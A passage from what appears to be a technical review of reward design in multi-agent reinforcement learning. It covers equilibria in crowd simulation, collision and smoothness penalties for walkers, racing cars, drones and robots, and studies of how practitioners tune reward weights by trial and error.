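A Nash equilibrium is a combination of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. When w is above 1, this example has three. In two of them, one walker always goes straight and the other always steps aside, so there are no collisions and raising w changes nothing. In the third, each walker goes straight with probability 1/w, so raising w from 2 to 4 reduces collisions from one encounter in four to one in sixteen. The effect of raising the penalty therefore depends on which equilibrium the agents have reached.

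If both walkers run the same network and receive identical observations, they get the same probabilities, so only the third equilibrium is possible. But the walkers in the 2022 experiments also observe their own position and orientation in the scene, so one network can learn different behaviour for different groups.

When Kwiatkowski and colleagues changed the observations or controls at the crossing, one group often walked efficiently to its goals while the other stood still. The success rate levelled off at 50%, and energy use was very low. This outcome may be stable because a walker who set off alone from the waiting group would step into a stream of people. The walker would also have little time to wait for the stream to pass, since a 20-metre walk at 1.33 m/s takes 15 of the 16.7 seconds available. Kwiatkowski and colleagues report the pattern but do not test why it persists.

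Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, explain that because the other agents also change during training, the same action in the same situation can lead to a different result. Early on, all the agents move erratically, and a walker may get hit whatever it does. A large penalty can teach it to stand still, out of the way. Walking might become safe under the same penalty once the others have learned to avoid it, but a walker that no longer moves will not learn this.

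A low collision rate among agents that trained together may also depend on a convention that other agents do not share. Geles and colleagues trained four drones at once, each with its own network. The drones almost never collided because they had settled on different racing lines. When drones running copies of the same network raced each other, they completed only about 60% of the race on average.

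### Does shaping remain harmless with several learners?

Potential-based shaping leaves a single agent's best policy unchanged. Devlin and Kudenko proved that with several learners, it leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged. If the other agents' policies stay fixed, the single-agent result applies to the remaining agent, so shaping does not change its best response. This holds for each agent, so shaping neither removes equilibria nor adds new ones.

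*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) also proves that any extra reward that is not potential-based changes the equilibria in at least one task. The progress term in most crowd rewards is not exactly potential-based when the agent discounts future rewards, so the guarantee that equilibria stay the same does not cover it.

The theorem does not determine which equilibrium the agents will reach. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a small two-agent game. The first agent chooses between a safe option worth 9 and a risky one worth 10 if the two agents then choose the same action and −10 if they do not. Coordinating and playing safe are both equilibria. Each experiment consisted of 100 training runs.

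| Extra reward | Runs that learned to coordinate |
|---|---|
| None | 72% |
| Potential that favours coordination | 100% |
| Potential that favours mismatched actions | 0% |

With the misleading potential, the agents learned to play safe instead. They did not settle on mismatched actions, because mismatching is not an equilibrium. When Devlin and Kudenko gave a non-potential-based bonus for mismatched actions, the agents did learn to mismatch.

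Shaping changes the outcome by changing what agents try early in training, which also changes what the other agents experience. In a crowd, a potential based on straight-line distance could discourage early detours and steer walkers towards an equilibrium in which others have to give way, though none of these studies tests that prediction. *ARMS* (2026), a method that designs shaping rewards automatically for several learners, still builds on the 2011 result and reports that more exploration helps agents avoid settling too early on poor behaviour.

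### Collision penalties in racing

Racing makes the balance especially hard because an agent can lose by being too cautious or break the rules by being too aggressive. In *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) trained a program called GT Sophy to race expert players of a realistic driving game. The program's reward was a hand-tuned weighted sum that included up to three collision penalties.

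The first collision penalty was a fixed amount for touching another car, whoever was at fault. The second applied when the agent hit a car from behind and grew with the square of the difference in speed. On the fastest track, raising the first penalty made the agent "very timid". Wurman and colleagues therefore added a third penalty there, mainly for rear-ending or sideswiping a car on a straight and for collisions in curves, except those where an opponent hit the agent from behind.

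Removing parts of the collision penalties made the agent much more aggressive, and test drivers and race stewards judged it too unsportsmanlike. Wurman and colleagues also tried penalising the agent according to its blame for a collision, but the stewards and drivers found those policies much too aggressive too. Perhaps an agent penalised only for its own mistakes has too little reason to allow for those of other drivers. For the final races, the team returned to penalising every collision, with extra penalties for those that were probably unacceptable.

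The agent's behavior also depended on its opponents during training. It became too aggressive when it trained only against the game's built-in drivers, and less competitive when it trained against aggressive opponents. Training only against copies of itself left it unprepared for people, who might brake a fraction of a second earlier than it expected before a difficult corner. Wurman and colleagues therefore trained it against a mix of opponents.

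GT Sophy lost its first team event against four leading human drivers by 86 points to 70 and won the rematch by 104 to 52. Wurman and colleagues changed the network, training, rewards and opponents between the two events, so it is unclear how much the collision penalties contributed to the improvement.

Geles and colleagues report a more systematic sweep for their drones. When another drone is less than 0.2 metres away, the penalty at each step is

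(λv + 1) × exp(−7d)

where v is the speed in metres per second and d is the distance beyond the collision radius, divided by that radius. The same λ also sets how much the final crash penalty grows with speed. For each value of λ, four policies raced in groups of four identical drones. Lower values produced faster laps and more crashes, and higher values produced slower, safer flight. Geles and colleagues chose 0.01, at which the drones completed over 89% of the race on average.

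The sweep changes only part of the penalty. At 15 m/s, the first factor is 1.15 with λ = 0.01 and 1.30 with λ = 0.02, so doubling λ raises the penalty by 13%. Most of the penalty remains when λ = 0, so the results do not show what would happen if the whole penalty doubled or disappeared.

The opponents that drones trained against also affected their safety. In 64,000 simulated races with mixed opponents, drones that had trained against their own earlier versions completed about 80% of the race, with an average lap of 5.06 seconds. Adding other kinds of opponents to their training raised completion further and cut the average lap to 4.96 seconds. Drones that had trained alone were slightly faster, at 4.93 seconds, and took first place most often, but they crashed in most races.

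### Does a penalty tuned at one density work at another?

A penalty that works in a sparse crowd may make walkers in a dense one stand still. In the earlier calculation for the crossing, walking is worth about 230 more than standing still, before collision penalties. A walker that expects n steps of contact therefore gains by walking only if the penalty per step is below about 230/n, which is 115 for two steps and 11.5 for 20. If twice as many people cause twice as much contact, this limit halves. Skilled walkers may avoid most of the contact, but beginners cannot, so high density is especially likely to cause problems early in training.

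None of these studies tuned the penalty at two densities in the same layout. The two 2022 sweeps can't isolate the effect of density because the circle and the crossing differ in shape as well as in the number of walkers.

The drone experiments come closer, since they vary the number of racers on one track. Policies trained with four drones completed about 90% of the race when four identical drones flew together in simulation. With eight, completion fell to 56%. The policies had never trained in such dense traffic, and Geles and colleagues did not retune the reward for it, so it is unclear whether the weights or the lack of practice caused the drop.

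Training across many densities may reduce the need to retune the weights. Cornelisse and colleagues used the same three weights in thousands of scenes with different numbers of cars, and performance was almost the same on new scenes as on the training scenes. But both sets of scenes came from the same collection of recordings, so the result does not show that the weights would work in much heavier traffic.

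*Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adjusts the penalty automatically, raising each agent's collision weight when its collisions exceed a set limit and lowering it otherwise. The count includes contacts with all neighbours, so the weight tends to rise in denser teams, even though a lower weight would be better for a crowd that is about to stop moving. With a limit of zero, every episode with a collision raises the weight until it reaches a maximum, which the designer still has to choose.

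## What does a smoothness term smooth, and what does it cost?

Designers use the word smoothness for several properties of motion, and an agent can do well on one and badly on another. A walker that zigzags at a constant 1.33 m/s has a steady speed but keeps changing direction. A car that brakes evenly to a halt has a large deceleration but little jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes.

The table lists the usual penalties before weighting. Here v is speed, **v** is velocity (speed with a direction), ω is the turning rate, aₜ is the action at step t and Δt is the length of a step.

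| What the term limits | Penalty at each step | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Speed outside a range | max(v − v_max, 0) + max(v_min − v, 0) | Any jump within the range |
| Deviation from a preferred speed v₀ | (v − v₀)², or another power of the difference | Sharp turns at speed v₀ |
| Acceleration | ‖**v**ₜ − **v**ₜ₋₁‖² / Δt² | Steady motion at any speed |
| Jerk | ‖**v**ₜ − 2**v**ₜ₋₁ + **v**ₜ₋₂‖² / Δt⁴ | Constant acceleration |
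| Turning rate | ω² | Braking and speeding up in a straight line |
| Change of action | ‖aₜ − aₜ₋₁‖² | Depends on what the action controls |

A penalty on changes in the action limits acceleration if the action sets velocity, and jerk if the action sets acceleration.

The penalty also depends on whether the changes in speed are squared. Suppose a walker goes from standing still to 1.5 m/s, either in one step or in 15 equal steps. The changes add up to 1.5 either way, so an unsquared penalty is the same for both. The squared changes add up to 2.25 for the sudden start and 0.15 for the gradual one.

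### Abrupt motion within the permitted range

The 2018 crowd reward of Lee and colleagues penalises only speeds and turning rates outside a set range. Walkers in their simulator have no inertia, so a walker can go from 0 to 1.5 m/s in a tenth of a second without penalty, an acceleration one and a half times that of gravity. It can also turn left and right on alternate steps at the maximum unpenalised rate, which swings its heading by 4.5 degrees every step but reduces its progress by less than 0.1%. The lower speed limit of −0.5 m/s has no effect, because the policy's output is limited to speeds between −0.2 and 2.0 m/s.

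This term does little to prevent jerky motion, but it also rarely interferes with collision avoidance. A walker can stop suddenly or swerve to avoid someone without incurring a smoothness penalty.

### The weight and exponent of a preferred speed

The 2022 crowd reward by Kwiatkowski and colleagues subtracts c × |v − 1.33|ᵖ at every step, where v is the agent's speed in m/s, the weight c is 0.75 and the exponent p is 1. To see how c affects speed, they calculated the return of a lone walker that covers 8 metres in a straight line at a constant speed of up to 2 m/s. With p = 1, the speed with the highest return is 2 m/s when c is below about 0.09 and 1.33 m/s when c is above that threshold.

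The threshold is roughly where the penalty for walking faster equals the extra reward for progress. The reward for progress is 1 per metre and a step lasts a twelfth of a second, so walking 1 m/s faster earns an extra 0.083 per step. The penalty for the same change is c. Both amounts grow in proportion to the extra speed, so the walker gains from every increase up to the limit if c is below about 0.083, and from none if c is above it. Discounting and the arrival bonus also affect the threshold, but their effects nearly cancel with these settings. Halving the time step would roughly halve the threshold, because the walker would incur the penalty twice as often.

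With p = 2, the penalty for a very small deviation is close to zero, so going slightly too fast is worthwhile. An agent that maximises only its immediate reward would walk at

1.33 + 0.083 / (2c)

metres per second, which is 1.39 for c = 0.75, 1.54 for c = 0.2 and 1.75 for c = 0.1. The best speed now changes gradually with the weight, but it also depends on the discount factor. Kwiatkowski and colleagues report 1.39 m/s for a discount factor of 0.99 and found that lower factors raise it further. Without discounting, hurrying brings no extra progress reward over the whole trip, and the best speed returns to 1.33 m/s.

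A designer might still prefer the higher exponent because its penalty for deviations is closer to the pattern of human energy use. Between 1 and 2 m/s, an exponent of 1.92 matched that pattern best. Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained crowds of 30 walkers on a circle and 50 at a crossing. They found that exponents above 1 could reduce energy use, but the best value differed between the two scenarios.

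### Why agents lengthen their path

A term that depends on speed but not direction penalises an agent for slowing down but not for taking a detour. Suppose a group of people blocks the agent's way, so that it cannot reach a goal 8 metres away in less than 8 seconds. At its preferred speed it would take 6 seconds, so it has to lose two seconds.

If the walker slows to 1 m/s, the 2022 reward subtracts 0.25 at each of 96 steps, or 24 in total. Standing still for two seconds and then walking normally incurs the same penalty. If the walker instead keeps its speed and swings 3.5 metres to the side, its path is 10.6 metres long, but it incurs no penalty because its speed is right throughout and its total progress is still 8 metres. Ignoring discounting, the detour earns 24 more than slowing down, although it takes 28% more energy.

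The 2018 range term does not create this incentive, since a walker can slow down without penalty. Kwiatkowski and colleagues' 2023 results partly fit this difference. At the narrow opening, where walkers have to queue, the reward for matching a preferred speed did much worse than penalizing only speeding, but it did better in the corridor.

### Halving acceleration at no cost in energy

The 2023 study also added acceleration to its energy formula. For motion in a straight line, a walker uses

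2.23 + |v × A + 1.26 × v × v′|

joules per second for each kilogram of body mass, where A is the acceleration and v′ is the speed one step earlier. At a steady 1.33 m/s this gives 4.46, as before. Speeding up at 1 m/s² adds about 30%.

The formula models walking as pushing against a drag force. A walker that stops pushing slows down by about 1.7 m/s every second and uses only its resting energy. Braking harder takes effort, but even at 3 m/s² it uses less energy than steady walking. The walker uses more energy later, when it has to regain its speed. Turning at constant speed takes almost no extra energy. The formula therefore discourages needless changes of speed while keeping the penalty for a sudden stop small, and it requires no separate smoothness weight.

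Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained crowds on the circle with and without this correction, in eight runs each. The correction halved the average acceleration, from 0.679 to 0.339 m/s². Energy use under the simpler formula, which ignores acceleration, was 50.47 without the correction and 49.77 with it, a difference smaller than the margins of error. Much of the original change in speed apparently did not help walkers reach their goals. The comparison does not include collisions, so the smoother walkers may have collided more or less often.

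### When smoothness conflicts with avoiding a collision

An emergency stop requires the strong acceleration that a smoothness term penalises. If a car travelling at speed v brakes evenly to a stop within a distance D, its deceleration is v²/(2D) and it brakes for 2D/v seconds. Over the whole stop, a penalty on squared acceleration adds up to its weight times v³/(2D), so halving the distance doubles the penalty.

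Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s, and its agent is penalised 0.2 times the squared acceleration each second and 10 for a collision (both weights are invented). If an obstacle appears 20 metres ahead, the penalty for stopping is 5, so the agent brakes. If the obstacle appears 8 metres ahead, the penalty for stopping is 12.5, so the agent gets a higher reward by hitting it, counting only these two terms. Yet stopping in 8 metres requires a deceleration of only 6.25 m/s², which ordinary brakes can achieve on a dry road.

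In a dense crossing, keeping up speed conflicts with waiting for a gap. Under the 2022 crowd weights, a walker that stands still to let someone pass loses about 1 per step, while one that brushes past at its preferred speed loses 0.05 per step of contact. The penalty for waiting is therefore about 20 times the penalty for touching someone, unless the contact slows the walker down.

Smoothing an agent's actions hurts its performance much less when the jerky motion serves no purpose. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* with an agent that tracks a target along a line. The best action equals the distance to the target, but standard algorithms learned to switch between extreme actions and overshot in both directions. Encouraging smooth actions brought the agent closer to the best policy.

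### Smoothing the policy instead of the reward

Mysore and colleagues did this without a smoothness reward. Their method, Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness (CAPS), subtracts two penalties from the quantity J that the policy update maximises:

J − λ_T ‖π(sₜ) − π(sₜ₊₁)‖ − λ_S ‖π(sₜ) − π(s̄ₜ)‖

where π(s) is the policy's action in state s. The temporal penalty, with weight λ_T, compares the actions in two successive states. The spatial penalty, with weight λ_S, compares the action in a state with the action in a slightly altered copy of it, s̄ₜ, so that small measurement errors do not change the action much. Researchers call such an addition to the training objective a regulariser.

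A smoothness reward affects the policy only through the return, which also includes the terms for progress, collisions and everything else. The gradient of the CAPS penalties can be computed directly through the policy network, so the value network does not have to learn about smoothness.

Exploration noise creates another difference. During training, the program usually adds random noise to the policy's average action. If the noise has variance σ² in each dimension and is independent from step to step, the expected squared change between two successive actions is

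‖average action at t − average action at t−1‖² + 2σ² for each dimension

A reward penalty on the actions taken applies to exploration noise as well as jitter. CAPS avoids this when it compares the policy's average actions. After training, the designer can remove the noise by always using the average action, although Kwiatkowski and colleagues warn that a walker may then get stuck on an obstacle or another agent.

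Mysore and colleagues tested CAPS on a small drone and compared it with the best controller from an earlier method that used elaborate smoothness rewards. The drone drew 22.9 amperes in flight with the earlier controller and an average of 4.9 with the CAPS controllers. The CAPS controllers tracked less accurately, with an error of 9.3 degrees per second against 5.2, but all ten could fly safely, while the earlier method had produced only a handful of usable controllers.

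CAPS still requires choosing weights. In *Beyond Action Residuals* (2026), a robot arm trained with both CAPS weights at 0.1 succeeded in 96% of 150 test layouts. With a spatial weight of 5, a temporal weight of 1 and a wider range of altered states, success fell to 73%.

### Reward penalties and regularisers compared

*Athena-WBC* (2026) most directly compares reward penalties, CAPS, Grad-CAPS and no smoothing. It trained a simulated humanoid robot to copy recorded human movements. *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced Grad-CAPS, which penalises changes in the rate at which the action changes, so a fast but steady movement is not penalised.

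| Smoothing | Success, general test | Success, hard test | Change of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward penalties | 98.2% | 91.8% | 0.54 |
| None | 99.5% | 95.3% | 1.46 |
| CAPS | 98.8% | 93.3% | 0.85 |
| Grad-CAPS | 99.0% | 93.4% | 0.56 |

The reward penalties reduced success, especially on the hard test. Grad-CAPS recovered a little under half of that loss with almost the same smoothness. But the penalties also discouraged effort, such as large torques, so smoothness alone may not explain the difference. In the training data, removing the penalties raised success on fast movements such as running and jumping from 96.4% to 98.8%, which suggests they had suppressed quick reactions the robot was capable of.

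Some of the robots trained without reward penalties also swayed slowly. Raising the weight of CAPS or Grad-CAPS did not stop this, because a slow sway changes the action very little from one step to the next.

A well-designed reward penalty can still compete with more complicated methods. In *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*, Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly a walking robot's arm and leg actions changed.

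| Method | Arms (rad/s) | Legs (rad/s) | Error in walking speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward penalty on changes of action | 4.57 | 11.99 | 0.28 |
| The same, plus a penalty on changes in the rate of change | 1.72 | 5.92 | 0.30 |
| Limit on the policy's sensitivity to its input | 1.76 | 8.75 | 0.28 |
| Separate limits for arms and legs | 0.65 | 5.02 | 0.30 |

The second penalty made the reward-based robot's arms as smooth as those of the robot with limited sensitivity, and its legs smoother. The first penalty, as printed, is not squared, so for a single joint it can't distinguish a sudden change from a gradual one in the same direction. The second penalty may have supplied that distinction.

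The smoothest robot, trained with Panchal and colleagues' own method, had joint speed limits of 5 rad/s for the arms and 20 rad/s for the legs. The legs' limit was higher because they have to react quickly to uneven ground. As a joint approaches its limit, the method treats the episode as increasingly likely to end, which reduces the expected future reward. Making this response steeper brought violations close to zero but raised the error in walking speed from 0.30 to as much as 0.38 m/s.

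### Smoothing later in training

The timing of a smoothness penalty can matter as much as its weight. *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026) kept only the temporal penalty of CAPS, in squared form, and raised its weight steadily from zero during training. The table shows the results for a simulated four-legged robot with one of two learning algorithms. The smoothness score measures rapid oscillation in the actions, so lower is better.

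| Temporal penalty | Return | Smoothness score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,656 | 2.29 |
| Half weight throughout | 3,129 | 0.53 |
| Full weight throughout | 2,572 | 0.29 |
| Rising from zero to full weight | 4,251 | 0.56 |

The rising penalty has the same average strength as the constant half weight and gave almost the same smoothness, but a much higher return. Ahn and colleagues suggest that the robot first learns what earns reward and then learns to do it smoothly. Across five tasks and both algorithms, their method lowered the smoothness score by 63% on average. On the three walking and hopping tasks, it was the only one of six regularisers that never reduced the average return, though many of the margins of error overlap.

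They also prove that the temporal penalty has some of the same effect as the spatial one. If two states can lead to the same next state, the penalty pulls both of their actions towards the action in that next state, and therefore towards each other. On average, the squared difference between the two actions is at most twice the temporal penalty.

Smoothing may still impair fast movements. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) reports 43% less oscillation on average than standard PPO, but a slightly lower return for a one-legged hopping robot. The paper attributes the lower return to too much smoothing where the robot needs rapid changes. When Ahn and colleagues ran the same method on that task, the return was slightly higher than without smoothing, so the loss may have been due to chance.

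Smoothness can determine whether an agent succeeds on a real robot. Ahn and colleagues trained an arm in simulation to hold its hand within 10 cm of a target for one second. Policies trained without smoothing, with CAPS and with their own method all succeeded every time in simulation. On the physical arm, the policy without smoothing oscillated and reached 3 of 36 targets, while the CAPS policy reached 18 and theirs reached 26. They tested only one trained policy per method. None of these robot studies involved crowds or traffic, where smoothing might also delay a reaction to another agent.

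### Filtering the actions after training

A designer can also leave training unchanged and filter the trained policy's actions, for instance by averaging the last few. This removes jitter but delays every reaction, and *ZAPS-DA* (2026) notes that the delay grows in proportion to the filter's length. Averaging over five steps of 0.1 seconds delays a steadily changing action by 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 10 m/s travels 2 metres.

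The policy may also perform badly with a filter it never trained with. Mysore and colleagues added several filters to a well-trained controller in their target-tracking task. Two caused slight overshoot and oscillation, and a third made the controller lose the target completely. The researchers suspect that the network had learned to rely on an immediate response to its actions and overcompensated when the response changed.

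*Empowering Multi-Robot Cooperation via Sequential World Models* (2025) filters earlier, during planning. The planner generates candidate action sequences by adding random noise to an average sequence, and the filter weakens rapid oscillations in the noise before the planner adds it. An oscillation at five times the filter's cutoff frequency keeps about 20% of its amplitude.

*ZAPS-DA* avoids the delay by smoothing recorded actions, so the filter can use actions from both before and after each moment. A second network then learns to produce the smoothed actions from the current observation. This training doesn't change the original policy, so the designer can compare the two networks to measure how much smoothing reduces the reward.

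## What goes wrong when weights are tuned by trial and error?

Designers usually set the reward weights, train an agent, watch what it does, then change a weight and train again until the behaviour looks right. For example, if simulated walkers keep bumping into each other, the designer raises the collision weight, and if they then stand still, the designer lowers it again. This can produce a good crowd, but the result depends on which few settings the designer happened to try, and on the algorithm and scenario used for the trials.

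### How designers choose weights in practice

During their audit of driving rewards, Knox and colleagues asked the researchers how they had designed their rewards, and received descriptions of the process for eight papers. In all eight cases, the researchers had written a weighted sum and then adjusted its weights or terms by hand until the agent learned a satisfactory policy.

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 22 had used trial and error on their most recent reward function. Most judged a reward function by watching the trained agent. Six plotted the return, which is a poor guide because changing the weights also changes how the return is calculated.

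Both samples are small, but later work describes the same practice. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that most practitioners use trial and error. *MENTOR* (2025), which trains language models to use tools, explains that an exhaustive search would take too much computation. Its designers instead log each sub-reward during training and change the weights when one sub-reward dominates the others or training becomes unstable.

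In the 2023 survey, 15 of the 24 practitioners had started from someone else's reward function, so weights often carry over from one project to the next. Published weights differ widely, however, even among rewards for robots that move around people. The collision penalty is twice the arrival bonus in *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation* and equal to it in *OpenSocInt* (2026), where both are 500. Van Der Meer and colleagues set the penalty for hitting a person at half the arrival bonus, and the collision penalty is a quarter of the bonus in *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* (2025). The comparison is rough because the dense terms also differ.

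### The cost of a thorough search

Kwiatkowski and colleagues needed one to five hours to train a crowd with eight seeds in parallel, depending on the number of walkers and the difficulty of the scene. Trying five values for each of four weights gives 5⁴ = 625 settings, and testing them all with eight seeds would take 26 to 130 days on one machine. Since only the ratios between weights affect the best policy, the designer can fix one weight and search the other three, which reduces the search to 125 settings and 5 to 26 days.

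Other simulations are much slower. In *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025) trained simulated human arms with realistic muscles, and each run took 12 to 72 hours. At that speed, training once with each of 125 settings would take between two months and a year.

Researchers sometimes run large searches. Kwiatkowski and colleagues used 1,800 runs to choose their learning settings, which would have been enough to test 225 sets of reward weights with eight seeds each.

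### What quick searches miss

A coarse grid can miss the value at which behaviour changes. In one task studied by Selder and colleagues, an arm must press the correct one of four buttons. The reward combines a bonus for pressing the button, a penalty for distance from it and, in most versions, a penalty for effort. Agents approached the button but usually failed to press it when the bonus weight was 0.25, whereas at 0.5 they succeeded in every trial under all but one of the effort penalties. A designer who tried only 0 and 0.25 would conclude that the bonus is useless, but would conclude that its size hardly matters after trying only 0.5, 8 and 50. Similarly, a grid of 0.1, 1 and 10 for the speed weight in the 2022 crowd reward would miss the threshold near 0.09, below which a lone walker does best at top speed.

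Changing one weight at a time from a single starting point covers only 17 of the 625 settings in the example above, so it can miss combinations that work well. In the button task without an effort penalty, agents succeeded in nearly all trials with both the bonus and the distance term. They succeeded in less than a quarter with either term alone, so a designer who tested the terms separately would have rejected both.

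The best weight can also depend on a setting outside the reward. *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (2026) reports an example from a related problem, steering a trained robot policy with a weighted sum. The best fixed weight was 1 at a steering step size of 8, but that weight's score fell to 55.6% at a step size of 32. A weight of 0.1 still performed well at the largest step size but did worse at the smallest.

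With few seeds, a designer can mistake luck for an effect of the weights. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* tested whether raising the collision penalty from 0.2 to 10 would make a robot arm keep its distance from two pillars that it could not observe. Ten arms, each with a different seed, were trained at the higher penalty with pillars 3 cm in radius, then tested with pillars 5.5 cm in radius. On average, they reached the goal without a collision in 18% of episodes, but two of the ten did so in at least half. A designer who trained only one arm would have had a one-in-five chance of getting one of those two and concluding that the higher penalty works. A designer who trained three would have had about an even chance of getting neither.

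The same study shows the danger of tuning in a single scenario. A second reward kept the small collision penalty and added a penalty for coming close to a pillar.

| Reward | Safe success, 3 cm pillars | Safe success, 5.5 cm pillars |
|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty only | 92.5% | 9.5% |
| With added proximity penalty | 94.3% | 89.4% |

At the pillar size used in training, the difference between the two rewards was not statistically significant. A designer who tested only that size would have had no reason to choose the better reward, and might have preferred the simpler one.

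Short training runs can also mislead a designer. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers often compare rewards in short runs and then train the final agent for longer. Such comparisons favor a reward that speeds up early learning, even if another would produce a better policy in the end.

### Rewards that work in only one setting

Booth and colleagues call a learning algorithm, its settings and the environment a learning context. A reward function r₁ is overfit if some alternative r₂ satisfies both

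M_tuned(r₁) > M_tuned(r₂) and M_all(r₁) < M_all(r₂)

where M is the average score on the task metric, first in the contexts where the designer tuned the reward and then across a wider range of contexts. The definition adapts the usual idea of overfitting in machine learning, where a model fits its training data well but predicts new data badly.

They looked for this effect in a small task called Hungry Thirsty. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner, water in another and walls in between. In each of 200 steps, it can move in one of four directions, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it ate in the previous step, and it can eat only at the food and only when it is not thirsty. Thirst returns with 10% probability at each step, so the agent has to keep going back to the water. The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry.

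A reward function for this task is a set of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Booth and colleagues chose each number from nine values between −1 and 1, discarded combinations that obviously rewarded the wrong behaviour, and kept the remaining 5,196. They trained ten agents on each reward function with Q-learning, a method that stores an estimated return for every action in every state. They repeated the training with other discount factors and with another learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the estimates.

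To compare two contexts, they ranked all the rewards by task metric in each and calculated Kendall's tau (τ), which is 1 when the two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. If there are no ties, a randomly chosen pair of rewards has the same order in both contexts with probability (1 + τ)/2.

| Contexts compared | Rewards | Kendall's tau | Same order |
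|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 | 54% |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 | 52% |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 | 56% |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 | 56% |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 | 63% |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 | 57% |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 | 50% |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 | 48% |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 | 47% |
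| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 | 46% |

A2C is a policy-gradient method related to PPO, and DDQN is a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network. Training neural networks takes longer, so the comparison of algorithms used only 107 rewards. All of them came from the study of practitioners described below and encoded the task correctly when food and water were close together. With so few rewards, chance could produce most of these small correlations, but a strong correlation would have been visible.

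Some reward functions did well in one context and almost completely failed in another. One gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Over 1,000 training runs with a discount factor of 0.8, agents avoided hunger on about 47 steps per episode, averaged over all of training. With a discount factor of 0.99, the average was about 6.

The near-zero correlations may overstate the problem for a designer who cares only about the final policy. The score covers every training episode, so two rewards that lead to the same policy can rank differently because one leads to it sooner. Changing the discount factor also changes which policy is best under a given reward. With a factor of 0.5, food five steps away counts for 3% of its value. The learning rate does not change which policy is best, so its correlation of 0.11 is better evidence of overfitting.

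Chance also affects the rankings, since each score is an average of only ten runs. Booth and colleagues retested a reward that had produced one of the largest differences between DDQN and A2C, with an average of 46 steps per episode for DDQN and almost none for A2C. In 30 new runs, the averages were about 28 and 3. The difference was still large, but it had shrunk by nearly half.

The rankings agreed better at the top than the overall correlations suggest. The best reward with a discount factor of 0.99 gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and 0.5 when it was not. In a retest over 1,000 runs, it did about as well as the original winner for a discount factor of 0.5 and better than the original winner for 0.8, but much worse than the winner at the higher learning rate. This reward depends only on hunger, so in episodes of fixed length it ranks policies exactly as the task metric does. Among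 the 107 rewards, the task metric was the best for both PPO and A2C. In this task, a reward close to the metric was often a safer choice than more elaborate shaping.

### What 30 practitioners did with an hour

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people design rewards for Hungry Thirsty. More than half were doctoral students, and all had studied reinforcement learning in depth or used it in research. Each had about an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, train agents, and submit the best combination. The ten best earned a bonus of $10.

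Participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average. All but one used shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the task metric alone.

Booth and colleagues checked the submitted rewards by computing the best policy under each one and measuring how often that policy avoided hunger. Of the 30 rewards, 25 led to the right behaviour when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. The other 16 (53%) therefore did not encode the task in every layout, although participants knew the layout would vary.

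The program placed food and water at random for each new agent, and four of the 12 possible placements put them in opposite corners, which was the harder case. Someone who trained four agents had about a 20% chance of never seeing it.

Booth and colleagues tested for overfitting among the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts. They retrained agents on every reward these participants had tried, using three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22 (68%), an earlier reward clearly beat the submitted one with at least one algorithm. One participant abandoned a reward under which DDQN agents avoided hunger on about 28 steps per episode and submitted one under which they almost never ate.

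The 68% figure depends on a lenient test. A rejected reward had to beat the final choice by only four steps in a 200-step episode, and a typical participant had three rejected rewards, each of which could do so with any of three algorithms. When Booth and colleagues instead compared averages across the three algorithms, 11 of 24 participants (46%) had overfit.

More attempts do not necessarily produce a better reward. Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to tune the eight reward weights in Lunar Lander, a standard task in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. Participants tuned without training agents. For each pair of recorded flights, they checked whether their weights gave the higher return to the flight an expert preferred. Six participants also saw a score for overall agreement with the expert, the same score Muslimani and colleagues had tested in 2025.

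Participants without the score changed the weights 50 times on average, and agents trained on their final rewards landed on the pad 20% of the time. Participants with the score made 44 changes, and their agents succeeded 63% of the time. The average and standard error for the first group are consistent with one person's reward working every time and the other four never working. With groups this small, the size of the benefit is very uncertain, but 50 adjustments did not guarantee success.

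### Scoring moments instead of whole trips

Participants' main error in the Hungry Thirsty study was to score each state by how good it seemed on its own, and 83% of them reasoned this way in their comments while working. For example, being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, so it gets 1, being both is worst, so it gets −1, and the other two states get values in between. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time.

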